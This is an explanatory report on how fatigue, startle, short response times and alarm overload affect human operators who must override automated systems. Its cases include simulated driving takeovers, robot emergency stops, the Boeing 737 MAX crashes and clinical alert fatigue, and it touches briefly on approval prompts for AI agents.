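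Many shift workers instead sleep too little for several nights in a row. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* suggests that this weakens only some responses to feedback. People in the study still responded to immediate rewards but seemed to put less effort into combining outcomes over time. If the same holds for automated advice, operators might give too much weight to a run of recent successes and too little to small errors that build up slowly. This account of sleep loss is one possible reading of the study's data, and it has not been tested with operators.

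### Fatigue from watching a system that works

Automation can also tire people who have slept well. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, a broader exhaustion that can come from hard mental work or long passive monitoring. A driver can be fatigued without being drowsy. Both conditions leave the driver with less attention for understanding the situation when taking over.

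Most of the evidence comes from simulated self-driving cars that prompt the driver to take over when the automation reaches its limits. In *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues tested 60 drivers. Half drove in the evening after sleeping an average of 4 hours 52 minutes, and the other half drove in the daytime after almost eight hours of sleep. Within each half, some drove manually, while others let the automation drive and had nothing else to do. Trained observers rated sleepiness from the drivers' faces every five minutes.

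The fuller account of the experiment, UDV's *Tiredness and level 3*, published by the German insurers' accident research body, gives the approximate time by which half of each group had become moderately tired:

| Sleep the night before | Automation driving | Driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Normal | 35 minutes | Few signs of tiredness after an hour |

Automation thus made rested people tired slightly sooner than short sleep did in people driving by hand. Some of the drivers with automation fell asleep. In a newer experiment, reported in *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue*, Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) found signs of sleepiness in 80% of participants after 50 minutes of automated driving with no other task. Almost half had to make an effort to stay awake.

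The effect on the takeover itself is less clear. In the German experiment, heavy rain began, the car signalled the driver to take over, and five seconds later the vehicle ahead braked hard. Ninety per cent of the drivers with automation had switched it off within six to seven seconds. They needed 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and the speedometer, which UDV treats as a sign that they understood the situation. Their driving afterwards was not clearly worse than that of people who had been driving manually.

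These figures do not show how much tiredness slowed anyone down, because the researchers triggered the takeover when the short sleepers became moderately tired, and the rested drivers with automation were about as tired by the time of their own takeover. UDV had to compare the tired drivers with alert drivers from an earlier study, and found that they took about as long as alert drivers who were absorbed in another task. The glance at the speedometer is also a rough measure, since people who had been driving by hand all along took 10.4 seconds on average to make it, compared with 12.2 seconds for those with automation, according to Vogelpohl and colleagues. The experiment stopped at moderate tiredness for the short sleepers, so it offers little evidence about truck drivers or nurses after a week of nights.

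*Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a review of 29 studies by Pan, Logan and colleagues, found that giving drivers something else to do reduced drowsiness but made takeovers worse, for instance by delaying braking. Scheduled periods of manual driving helped drivers stay alert and take over faster. Pan and colleagues add that the studies have not established how drowsiness affects takeovers, and that too few of them used real roads.

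### Waking up to intervene

Doctors on call and pilots on long flights sometimes have to act straight after a nap. For a while after waking, people think slowly and feel sleepy, a state called sleep inertia. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of sleep inertia in 24 people who had been told to sleep no more than four hours the night before. They slept in a simulated self-driving car for up to an hour and then had 30 seconds to take over.

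Drivers made more errors after waking from the deeper stages of sleep than when they had already been awake. Their brain activity still showed the slow waves typical of sleep, but their heart rates had risen. Tomzig and colleagues suspect that having to act at once stressed drivers whose brains were not yet fully awake. A monitor that measures alertness by heart rate alone could therefore classify a half-asleep operator as ready.

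In 2011, seven passengers were injured in an incident on an Air Canada flight. The first officer had returned to duty less than a minute after waking from a nap, and investigators identified sleep inertia as the main cause. Aviation guidelines recommend waiting 15 to 20 minutes after waking. The incident shows that an intervention can itself cause harm, since a person who has just woken may override a system that was working properly.

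### Clinicians late in a shift

Field evidence on tired clinicians is much weaker than these simulator results, and most of it does not measure hours on duty. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study by Slight and colleagues in UK hospitals, in which nurses who received more than 20 software alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. Busy wards may produce more alerts and more tired nurses, so the comparison cannot show that either the alerts or the fatigue caused the overrides.

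*Barriers to Protocol Adherence in Emergency Departments and Evidence-Based Strategies* discusses decision fatigue, in which making many decisions in a row erodes careful reasoning. It suggests that emergency staff rely more on intuition as a long shift goes on and may then depart from protocols. Intuition might lead a tired doctor either to accept automated advice uncritically or to dismiss it in favour of a familiar diagnosis.

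Some researchers hope that AI could relieve strained staff by filtering out unimportant information. *Human-centered digital ecosystem* describes this idea as theoretical and warns that a badly tuned filter could hide important findings or give staff more to verify. Override designers need to know whether clinicians catch fewer wrong recommendations in the tenth hour of a shift than in the second. Finding out requires a study that records both the hour and whether the advice was right.

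### Startle, surprise and narrowed attention

Fatigue builds up over hours, while acute stress can begin in an instant. Researchers distinguish between two reactions to a sudden event, startle and surprise. Startle is an immediate physical and emotional response to something abrupt and threatening. It begins within about a tenth of a second with a reflex such as a blink or flinch, and can continue as a racing heart and rapid breathing. Surprise is the response to an event that does not fit a person's expectations and that they have to explain. Either reaction can occur with little or none of the other. For example, a thunderclap may startle a pilot who is expecting a storm without surprising them much, while a display that silently goes dark may only surprise them.

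Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. They had 26 professional pilots fly eight scenarios in a moving simulator, with events including an engine failure, a stuck flap, cargo sliding towards the tail, a lightning strike and a false stall warning. Meanwhile, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and had to click once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Slower answers meant the pilot had less spare mental capacity. After each flight, the pilots rated how startled and how surprised they had been from 1 to 5.

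Answers were 49 milliseconds slower for each additional point of startle. Surprise had no separate effect once the researchers had allowed for startle and for differences between the scenarios and the pilots. This does not show that surprise is harmless, because the more surprising scenarios, which tended to produce slower answers, were also more startling. The events may also have been too easy to explain to require much thought.

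The demands of flying affected performance more than either reaction did. Moving from the bottom to the top of the startle scale would add about 200 milliseconds to response times, but the engine failure alone added 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off and lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. When pilots had to correct the aircraft by hand, their answers remained slower throughout the 28 seconds of measurement. They recovered quickly after the lightning strike and the blank display, which required no correction. The false stall warning also required none, but it caused lasting disruption, possibly because the noise continued. A false alarm can therefore reduce the operator's capacity to recognise it as false.

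More experienced pilots slowed down less. They also tended to be older, so the data do not separate the effect of practice from that of age. Chen and colleagues caution that the pilots knew they were in no danger and that real emergencies would probably startle people more. The clicking task measured spare capacity, not the quality of the pilots' decisions.

How long a startle impairs someone depends on the task. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* reports experiments by Thackray and Touchstone in which a startling noise impaired simple reactions for one to three seconds and information processing for 30 to 60 seconds. An operator might therefore be able to press a stop button almost at once but need up to a minute before comparing two readings reliably. An operator who must make a judgement immediately after a loud alarm is likely to do so while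 still impaired.

Stress can also narrow attention, so that a person concentrates on the apparent threat and notices less of everything else. *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology* argues that clinicians may fixate in this way on AI recommendations, such as interpretations of fetal heart traces or predictions of haemorrhage, because these seem authoritative and suppress the doubt that the clinicians' own reasoning would have raised. The warning is plausible, but the paper argues that the risk exists without estimating how often doctors in an emergency would miss contrary signs. The pilot experiments cannot provide an estimate either, because the pilots were not weighing advice.

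Well-practised actions hold up better under stress than careful reasoning does. Aviation Safety Magazine explains that extensive practice makes a task largely automatic, so it needs less working memory and less conscious control of attention. This helps a pilot whose practised response suits the emergency, but it may hurt an operator who has accepted a system's recommendation thousands of times and rejected it twice, because accepting is then the practised response. The experiment with reversed numbers suggests that going a long time without sleep would make that habit even harder to break.

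### The step that each state harms most

Few of these experiments measured all five steps of an intervention, so matching states to steps is partly a matter of judgement.

| State | Step it seems to harm most | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One night without sleep | Recovering, especially after an aid has been doing the work; verification may even improve | Weak: one experiment with 32 students and a single wrong diagnosis each |
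| Two nights without sleep | Deciding to change course when a familiar rule stops working | Moderate: a randomised experiment with a large effect, supported by a review, but without automated advice |
| Low point of the body clock | Noticing signals that seem unimportant | Weak: a clear loss on one of many measures |
| Long passive monitoring | Noticing, because the operator becomes sleepy | Strong for sleepiness in simulated driving; weak for the quality of the takeover |
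| Just woken from deep sleep | Acting and recovering without new errors | Moderate: a simulator experiment with 24 people and an aviation incident |
| Startle | Verifying and deciding, for up to about a minute | Moderate: several experiments, though they measured general thinking speed and not overrides |
| Surprise | Deciding, because the operator must first explain the event | Weak: no separate effect in the pilot experiment |
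| Narrowed attention | Verifying against evidence outside the focus of attention | Weak for automated advice: mostly argument by analogy |

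## Working out whether the operator has enough time to intervene

An override prevents harm only if the operator completes it in time. Startle, sleep inertia and a second task all slow people down, so a designer has to check whether the time available is enough for someone in one of those states. The basic test is:

time until harm > time to perceive the problem + time to decide + time to reach the control + time for the system to stop

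The test has to hold for slow operators as well as average ones. If the time available equals the average response time, roughly half of operators will respond too late. *Response Timing*, a NASA paper by Haworth, Feary and Mumaw on cockpit warnings of low airspeed, recommends planning for the 95th percentile, the time within which 95 out of 100 crews respond.

Delays that have nothing to do with the crew also count. A warning system may take several seconds to announce a problem if other alerts are active. Large engines may then need more than 30 seconds to reach full power, according to one expert, and the aircraft still has to speed up and climb. Some of these delays overlap, so adding them all up can overstate the total.

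Haworth and colleagues conclude that an alert that comes too late has the same effect as no alert. Their example is the crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. Investigators put the low-airspeed warning at about 11 seconds before impact, too late for the crew to correct the problem.

### Stopping a robot arm

The test is easiest to apply to an industrial robot. People who program or repair a robot often stand within reach of its arm, holding a control box called a teach pendant that has an emergency stop button. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the worker's response into perceiving, deciding and moving the hand. The worker has to finish all three before the arm arrives:

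time to contact = distance to the worker / speed of the arm

(The paper prints this fraction upside down.)

Helander and colleagues apply the idea to an experiment by Sugimoto and others (1984). Participants pressed a button to make a robot rise, but it moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. They pressed the stop button after 0.53 seconds on average. A slow response, two standard deviations above the average, took 1.42 seconds.

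| Speed of the arm | Distance covered in 0.53 seconds | Distance covered in 1.42 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cm per second | 7 cm | 20 cm |
| 25 cm per second | 13 cm | 36 cm |

A person may need to have their face only 20 to 30 cm from the robot to see the work properly. A Japanese safety association recommended a speed limit of 14 cm per second. The American and international standards of the time allowed 25 cm per second, a limit that Helander and colleagues call arbitrary. An average response is fast enough at both speeds, but a slow one only at 14 cm per second.

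Even the lower limit leaves almost no margin. At 14 cm per second, the arm reaches a face 20 cm away in 1.43 seconds, so if a slow worker takes 1.42 seconds to press the button, the arm has a hundredth of a second to stop. Some workers will be even slower. Response times usually have a long tail of slow cases, and a lognormal distribution, which has this shape, would put about 4% of them beyond 1.42 seconds, compared with about 2% for a bell curve with the same average and spread.

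Helander and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which nine men pressed a button whenever a robot arm moved past its target. When the arm moved at 15 cm per second, they took about 0.40 seconds to respond and it overran by 6 cm. At 45 cm per second, they took 0.25 seconds, but the arm overran by 10.9 cm. The men noticed the faster movement sooner, but not by enough to make up for the extra speed.

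These men were quicker than Sugimoto's participants, probably because they expected overruns and had little else to do. A real worker may be reading a drawing or answering a colleague. The model allows for the effect of such a task on perception, but Helander and colleagues considered this effect the hardest part to estimate and gave no figure. If a colleague's question delayed a slow worker by one more second, the arm would travel 34 cm at the lower speed, and the worker would no longer be safe at any distance between 20 and 30 cm.

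### Reaching the button

Fitts's law predicts how long a hand takes to reach a target from the target's distance and size. Helander and colleagues use this version:

reach time = k × log₂(distance / button width + 0.5)

Here k is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. With k at 0.1 and a button 2.5 cm wide, the hand needs 0.1 × log₂(4.5) = 0.22 seconds to reach a button 10 cm away and 0.1 × log₂(32.5) = 0.50 seconds to reach one 80 cm away. At 25 cm per second, the arm moves another 7 cm in the extra 0.28 seconds. The law covers a single hand movement to a known target, so a designer has to add time for searching for the button or walking to it.

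In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) had twelve men rest their fingers on a mock pendant and hit its stop button when a robot moved erratically. Collins tested ten button positions and two button sizes, and timed each reach only from when the fingers left the pad. Average reach times ranged from 0.11 to 0.17 seconds.

A larger, better-placed button on the pendant saved at most 0.06 seconds. In Sugimoto's experiment, a slow response took 0.89 seconds longer than an average one. Most of that difference probably came from noticing and deciding, so once the button is within easy reach, a designer can save more time by making the dangerous movement easier to recognise.

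### Why a costly restart delays the stop

An operator who sees an odd movement has to decide whether it is dangerous. Helander and colleagues model this decision with signal detection theory, in which a person acts once the evidence passes a threshold called the criterion. A low criterion leads to more false alarms, where the operator stops a robot that was moving safely, and a high criterion leads to more misses, where the operator fails to stop a dangerous movement.

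The best criterion depends on how common danger is and how much each mistake costs. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, it is:

β = (share of odd movements that are safe / share that are dangerous) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The operator should stop the robot if what they see is at least β times as likely if the movement is dangerous as if it is safe. Suppose that one odd movement in 100 is dangerous and that the operator considers an injury 200 times as bad as a needless stop. Then β = 99 × 1/200, or about 0.5, so even fairly weak evidence justifies stopping.

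Suppose restarting becomes ten times as costly, perhaps because the production line loses half an hour and a supervisor has to approve the restart. The criterion rises to about 5. If dangerous movements look, on average, two standard deviations more alarming than safe ones, the operator now fails to stop 42% of them, up from 9%.

This calculation treats the decision as a single moment, but an operator watching a moving arm can also wait for stronger evidence, which arrives only as the arm comes closer. An operator who dreads the restart may notice the problem at once and still stop the robot too late. Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can raise the criterion too far. They add that people usually adjust their criterion less than the theory recommends, so wanting to avoid a restart may affect real decisions less than it does in this example.

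Managers can change the criterion through instructions and feedback. Designers can make a needless stop less disruptive, for instance with a pause that the operator can undo at once. The same reasoning applies to infusion pumps, because a nurse who has to re-enter the whole programme after stopping a pump has a reason to wait and see.

### How the estimate failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

The robot worker sees one problem and makes one response, whereas pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX faced several apparent problems at once, and the effect of their first response did not last. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

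Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail. It did this when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, was too high. On both flights, one of the two sensors gave a false high reading.

According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing's assessment of this hazard assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would immediately trim the aircraft (adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the control column) and would follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued.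 These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Boeing had pilots test the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. They felt the control column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor also set off the stick shaker, which noisily vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

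Three crews met the fault in flight, including one that flew the Lion Air aircraft on the trip before it crashed.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the previous flight | Countered several automatic movements before the captain cut off electric trim; he switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again | Landed safely after flying on with manual trim |
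| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 automatic movements in six minutes, but the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Partly countered the first movement, fully countered the second and then apparently cut off electric trim; apparently restored it about 32 seconds before impact, with the nose still heavy | MCAS pushed the nose down again; crashed, killing 157 people |

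MCAS stopped when a pilot corrected the trim with the switches on the control wheel, but it moved the stabiliser again if the sensor reading was still high five seconds later. The most natural override therefore lasted only five seconds, and the crew had to keep repeating it while they worked out what was wrong. For a lasting override, they had to recognise that the movements called for a different procedure and a different pair of switches.

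None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. The crashes cannot show how much of the delay those alerts caused, because training and experience also affect how quickly pilots recognise a fault. The NTSB's report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, which other authorities were investigating.

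### How long pilots take to respond

Guidance for test flights had helped make the assumptions seem reasonable. It tells test pilots to allow at least one second to recognise a fault and one to three seconds to react. According to *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, an international panel of regulators found that manufacturers seemed to have turned these delays into a design assumption that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. But a test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, and the panel could not find any studies that supported the figures.

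Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, reviewed the evidence on pilot response times for the FAA. The times vary widely with the situation:

| Situation | Time to respond |
|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance command after 40 seconds' warning of the other aircraft | Less than 2 seconds |
| Alert that requires immediate action | 8 to 11 seconds |
| Automation unexpectedly levels off during a descent | 18 seconds on average, for the 7 pilots out of 16 who responded correctly |
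| Bird strike with loss of thrust in both engines | 35 seconds, an assumption that accident investigators used in simulations |

The estimate of 8 to 11 seconds comes from simulator studies of one aircraft in the early 1980s. It allows two to three seconds to detect the message, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to begin doing it. Deciding takes longer than the other two steps combined, and conflicting alerts make that step harder. Cardosi and colleagues regard all simulator times as a best case, because fatigue, workload and other real conditions can lengthen them. They also warn against applying times from one group of pilots or one task to another.

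### What has changed since the crashes

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in late 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too high. Pilots therefore no longer have to repeat the same correction every few seconds.

In December 2020, the US Congress passed an aircraft certification law that, according to GAMA, requires manufacturers of new or amended airliner designs to use realistic assumptions about pilots' response times, based on tests, analysis or other technical validation. This requirement takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations that follow from an expert review. GAMA also recommended that the industry develop methods to check its assumptions with representative pilots, including the effect of surprise. Its working group later published a method for predicting flight crew errors, GAMA (2024),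 which begins by defining the assumptions and analysing the task.

The FAA updated its safety assessment rules in *System Safety Assessments* (August 2024). Its current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has separate sections on flight crew action and on justifying assumptions. How much these changes help will depend on whether manufacturers test the whole fault, with all its alerts, instead of a single symptom.

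The aircraft has changed too. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software checks that test whether each angle-of-attack sensor is behaving as it should, for example during take-off. If a sensor fails a check, the software blocks or replaces its data and displays "AOA FAIL" and the affected side. This should shorten the decision, because pilots no longer need a long checklist to find the faulty sensor. They can also turn off a stick shaker that is responding to a false reading.

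Boeing says the checks would have caught every failure of these sensors that its engineers found in several million flight records. The records cannot include kinds of failure that have not yet happened, and the switch for the stick shaker is a backup for those.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the first model with this system, on 20 October 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that it is also the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out two deadlines for the rest of the MAX fleet, which started with the approval. Newly built aircraft must have the improvements from October 2027, and older aircraft must have them to fly after October 2029.

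### Taking over an automated car

Car experiments provide far more measurements than aviation does, including measurements of distracted people. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took a little under three seconds on average to resume control, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they were doing a visual task, especially when they were holding a device such as a phone. Experiments with longer average times also had more variation between drivers, so a distraction that slows the average driver may slow the slowest drivers even more.

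Drivers also took over faster in urgent situations. Response times from emergency tests may therefore understate the time drivers need, since people who have to act at once may do so before they understand the traffic. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers take over at their own pace. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and typically took longer if they had been reading.

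At 108 km/h a car travels 30 metres per second, so it covers 90 metres in three seconds and 780 metres in 26. A designer who planned for the average urgent takeover would give many drivers too little time, even though they were behaving normally.

Taking the wheel is only part of the response. In the German experiment on tiredness, drivers typically switched off the automation several seconds before checking the mirror and the speedometer. The errors of drivers who had just woken from deep sleep showed that more time does not solve every problem.

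### Multiplying error rates for stress and short time

When safety analysts can't measure how often operators will fail, they often estimate it with human reliability analysis. They start with an error rate for ordinary conditions and multiply it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely.

SPAR-H, a method that the NRC published in 2005 for nuclear plants, starts with an error rate of 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action. For a diagnosis, the analyst multiplies the rate by 10 if the time is barely adequate and by 5 if the operator is under extreme stress:

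0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5

A control-room operator in both conditions would therefore misdiagnose the problem half the time. If the available time is inadequate, SPAR-H sets the probability of failure to 1, whatever the operator's skill.

Multiplying soon produces impossible results. If the operator is also tired enough to count as having "degraded fitness", SPAR-H applies another factor of 5, which gives a probability of 2.5. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, the method therefore uses a correction:

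probability = (base rate × combined factor) / (base rate × (combined factor − 1) + 1)

With a combined factor of 10 × 5 × 5 = 250, this gives 2.5 / 3.49, or about 0.72. The correction keeps the answer below 1, but it is not based on observations of tired, frightened operators who were short of time.

HEART, a method the British engineer Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s, multiplies the error rate by up to 11 for a shortage of time, close to SPAR-H's figure. But its factors for high emotional stress and disrupted sleep are only 1.3 and 1.1, much lower than SPAR-H's. The two methods define these conditions differently, so the factors are not directly equivalent, but the gap is too large to treat either set as a precise measurement.

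Multiplying the factors is also valid only if each condition has the same proportional effect regardless of the others. Stress and a shortage of time often occur together, and one can cause the other, so an analyst may count the same difficulty twice. Conversely, two conditions may do more harm together than the product of their factors indicates. A single factor for fatigue also fits poorly with the evidence that lost sleep harms some steps of an intervention more than others.

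The estimate depends above all on whether the analyst has recognised the conditions the operator would face. An analyst who pictured the MCAS fault as Boeing's simulator test presented it would have chosen mild factors and calculated a reassuringly low error rate. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and the industry that found no available method for estimating how likely people are to make errors when operating a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but was concerned that manufacturers still did not commonly use them.

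The multipliers are most useful for comparing designs. If one design leaves the operator barely adequate time and another leaves plenty, the second is very likely safer, even if the true error rates are unknown. An estimated error rate of 50% should be enough to make a designer look for a solution that does not depend on the operator. A very low estimate is a weaker reason to stop looking, because the analyst may have overlooked ways the operator could fail.

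### When the time is too short

If slow operators cannot finish in time, the designer can slow the process down, warn them earlier or remove steps from their response. If the time is still too short, the system must reach a safe state without the operator. Haworth and colleagues give examples of automation that already acts in such cases, including automatic braking and automatic responses to collision alerts.

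Suppose an infusion pump starts delivering a sedative at ten times the right rate, and the patient will be in danger after four minutes. A nurse on the ward might need 30 seconds to notice the alarm, 60 to leave another patient safely, 40 to walk to the bed and 60 to find the cause and stop the pump. That takes 190 seconds and leaves 50 to spare. But if leaving the other patient safely takes two minutes instead of one, the nurse stops the pump ten seconds too late. The pump should therefore limit the rate or stop by itself, and the alarm should call the nurse to deal with what follows.

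The right safe state depends on what the system is doing. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm, unless the arm has trapped someone. Stopping an infusion pump could kill a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug, so the pump might instead return to the last rate a clinician confirmed. A car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger for its occupants and the traffic behind.

An automatic response also needs reliable information. MCAS responded automatically to an apparently dangerous condition, but it was acting on data from a single faulty sensor. A pump that limits its own rate should therefore measure the flow independently of the software that sets the rate. Otherwise, one fault could cause an overdose and prevent the pump from detecting it.

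## Choosing which alarms and prompts reach a busy operator

An operator can respond to an alarm in time only if they read it and take it seriously. In hospitals and control rooms, an alarm that needs action usually arrives among many that don't. As alerts become numerous, repetitive or uninformative, people respond to them less, which researchers call alert fatigue.

Even accurate software can produce mostly false warnings if the danger it checks for is rare. Suppose one prescription in 200 is dangerous, and the software warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 prescriptions, 45 of the 50 dangerous ones produce a warning, but so do about 498 of the 9,950 safe ones. Of these 543 warnings, 45 are correct, or about 8%.

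A doctor who dismisses every warning is therefore right 92% of the time and gets back to work sooner. Each dismissal makes the next one easier, because harm rarely follows or the doctor doesn't see it. This resembles learned carelessness, in which people stop checking a reliable system, although these warnings are usually wrong.

### Volume, repetition and workload

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert the more often they see it.

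In one study, 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received about 1.6 million alerts over three and a half years. Of these, 1.27 million were reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 were warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. These are relative changes, so one more reminder per visit would go with a fall in acceptance from 20% to 14%, for example. The number accepted per visit would hardly change, since 20% of three reminders is 0.6 and 14% of four is 0.56. This is consistent with clinicians having time to act on only a limited number of reminders per visit, so that a new reminder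 mostly displaces an old one.

The number of patients or visits per year made no detectable difference, which is evidence against blaming alert fatigue on a heavy caseload. But a clinician with few visits a year can still be rushed during each one, and the records contained nothing about interruptions or time pressure, so the result does not show that clinicians read alerts equally well when hurried.

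The study was also observational. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit may have had sicker patients, for whom more of the reminders were unsuitable. Overload alone does not explain why clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between patients explains this. They also cite a review of earlier studies that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians dismissed.

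The evidence against desensitisation is weaker. Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders for long enough, and acceptance of five showed no steady decline. Acceptance of the sixth, for flu vaccination, peaked early and then fell, but later in the season more patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Clinicians who already received thousands of reminders a year may also have treated the new ones like the old ones from the first day. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

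Repeated alerts are the most promising ones to filter out. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. These repeats rarely worked as a second chance to catch a mistake. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats, and those who had dismissed a drug warning dismissed 99.9% of its repeats.

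A hospital should therefore cut repeated alerts and the number of alerts per decision before blaming busy staff for ignoring them. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which experts judged whether clinicians were right to dismiss drug-interaction warnings. The only factor associated with wrong dismissals was the number of unimportant alerts that arrived at the same time.

### What a high dismissal rate means

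A high dismissal rate means that alerts interrupt people without changing what they do at that moment, but the dismissals do not necessarily harm patients, because many are correct. For instance, a doctor may know that a patient has taken two interacting drugs together for years without trouble.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for clinicians. Ten reported how often clinicians dismissed alerts, but only three reported whether the dismissals were appropriate. Only one gave a working measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts.

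Ray and colleagues describe a study in which drug-interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate dismissals, although clinicians dismissed some other types of alert more often. They argue that general fatigue would lead people to dismiss all types at similar rates. These clinicians may instead have underestimated the danger of drug interactions, or the warnings may have been badly designed. If so, stating the severity more clearly might help more than showing fewer warnings, which could also leave out a dangerous interaction.

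Counting clicks can also hide responses that came later. A doctor might dismiss a warning about a blood thinner and then reduce the dose. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that had measured acceptance both from clicks on the warning and from later changes in the patient's record:

| Study | Accepted, by clicks | Accepted, by the patient's record |
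|---|---|---|
| Woods and colleagues | 26% | 41% |
| Slight and colleagues | 40% | 66% |
| McCoy and colleagues | 18% | 47% |

The higher figures may overstate the effect of warnings, since some doctors would have changed the prescription anyway. The reasons doctors give for dismissing a warning are not reliable evidence either. In another study that Hussain and colleagues cite, doctors said they would monitor the patient, but records showed monitoring in only 36% of those cases.

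Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure, and it would miss staff who were overloaded from the start. It can also mislead when most alerts are useless. In the example of the 543 warnings, a doctor who dismissed all of them would respond appropriately 92% of the time while missing every danger. Hospitals should therefore separately measure how often staff act on the alerts that deserve action.

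AI agents that ask a person to approve each command or file change raise the same problem. A user who has approved a hundred harmless requests has little reason to read the next one closely. The important measure is how often users refuse harmful requests. A high overall approval rate would not prove that users had stopped reading, because most requests may deserve approval. Designers can make users more likely to refuse harmful requests by letting the agent take easily reversible steps without asking, so that a prompt usually means something is at stake.

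### Who receives the alert, and how

Most of the prescribing systems that Hussain and colleagues reviewed interrupted the doctor with a pop-up window. In the studies that checked patients' records, doctors accepted an average of 39% of these warnings, compared with 62% of advice that reached them in other ways. In most of the alternative systems, a pharmacist received the alert and contacted the doctor if it seemed worthwhile.

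The comparison covers only 15 systems with pop-ups and seven without, in different hospitals and for different kinds of warning. A pharmacist also filters out irrelevant alerts, so the higher acceptance may come from better advice as much as from better delivery. Either way, the doctor is interrupted less often. The drawbacks are delay and the risk of overloading the pharmacist instead.

Hussain and colleagues found no clear gain from three common changes to the pop-up itself: ranking warnings by risk, adding a shortcut for the usual correction, and requiring a reason for dismissal. Requiring a reason also adds work to every correct dismissal.

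### Alarm floods in control rooms

A hospital warning usually concerns one decision, whereas an industrial fault can set off dozens of alarms within minutes. Control-room engineers call this an alarm flood. If a pump fails, the flow drops, a tank overfills and a reactor warms up, and each change triggers its own alarm. The 737 MAX crews faced a smaller version of this when one faulty sensor set off several alerts.

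A flood of alarms contributed to the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, concludes in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

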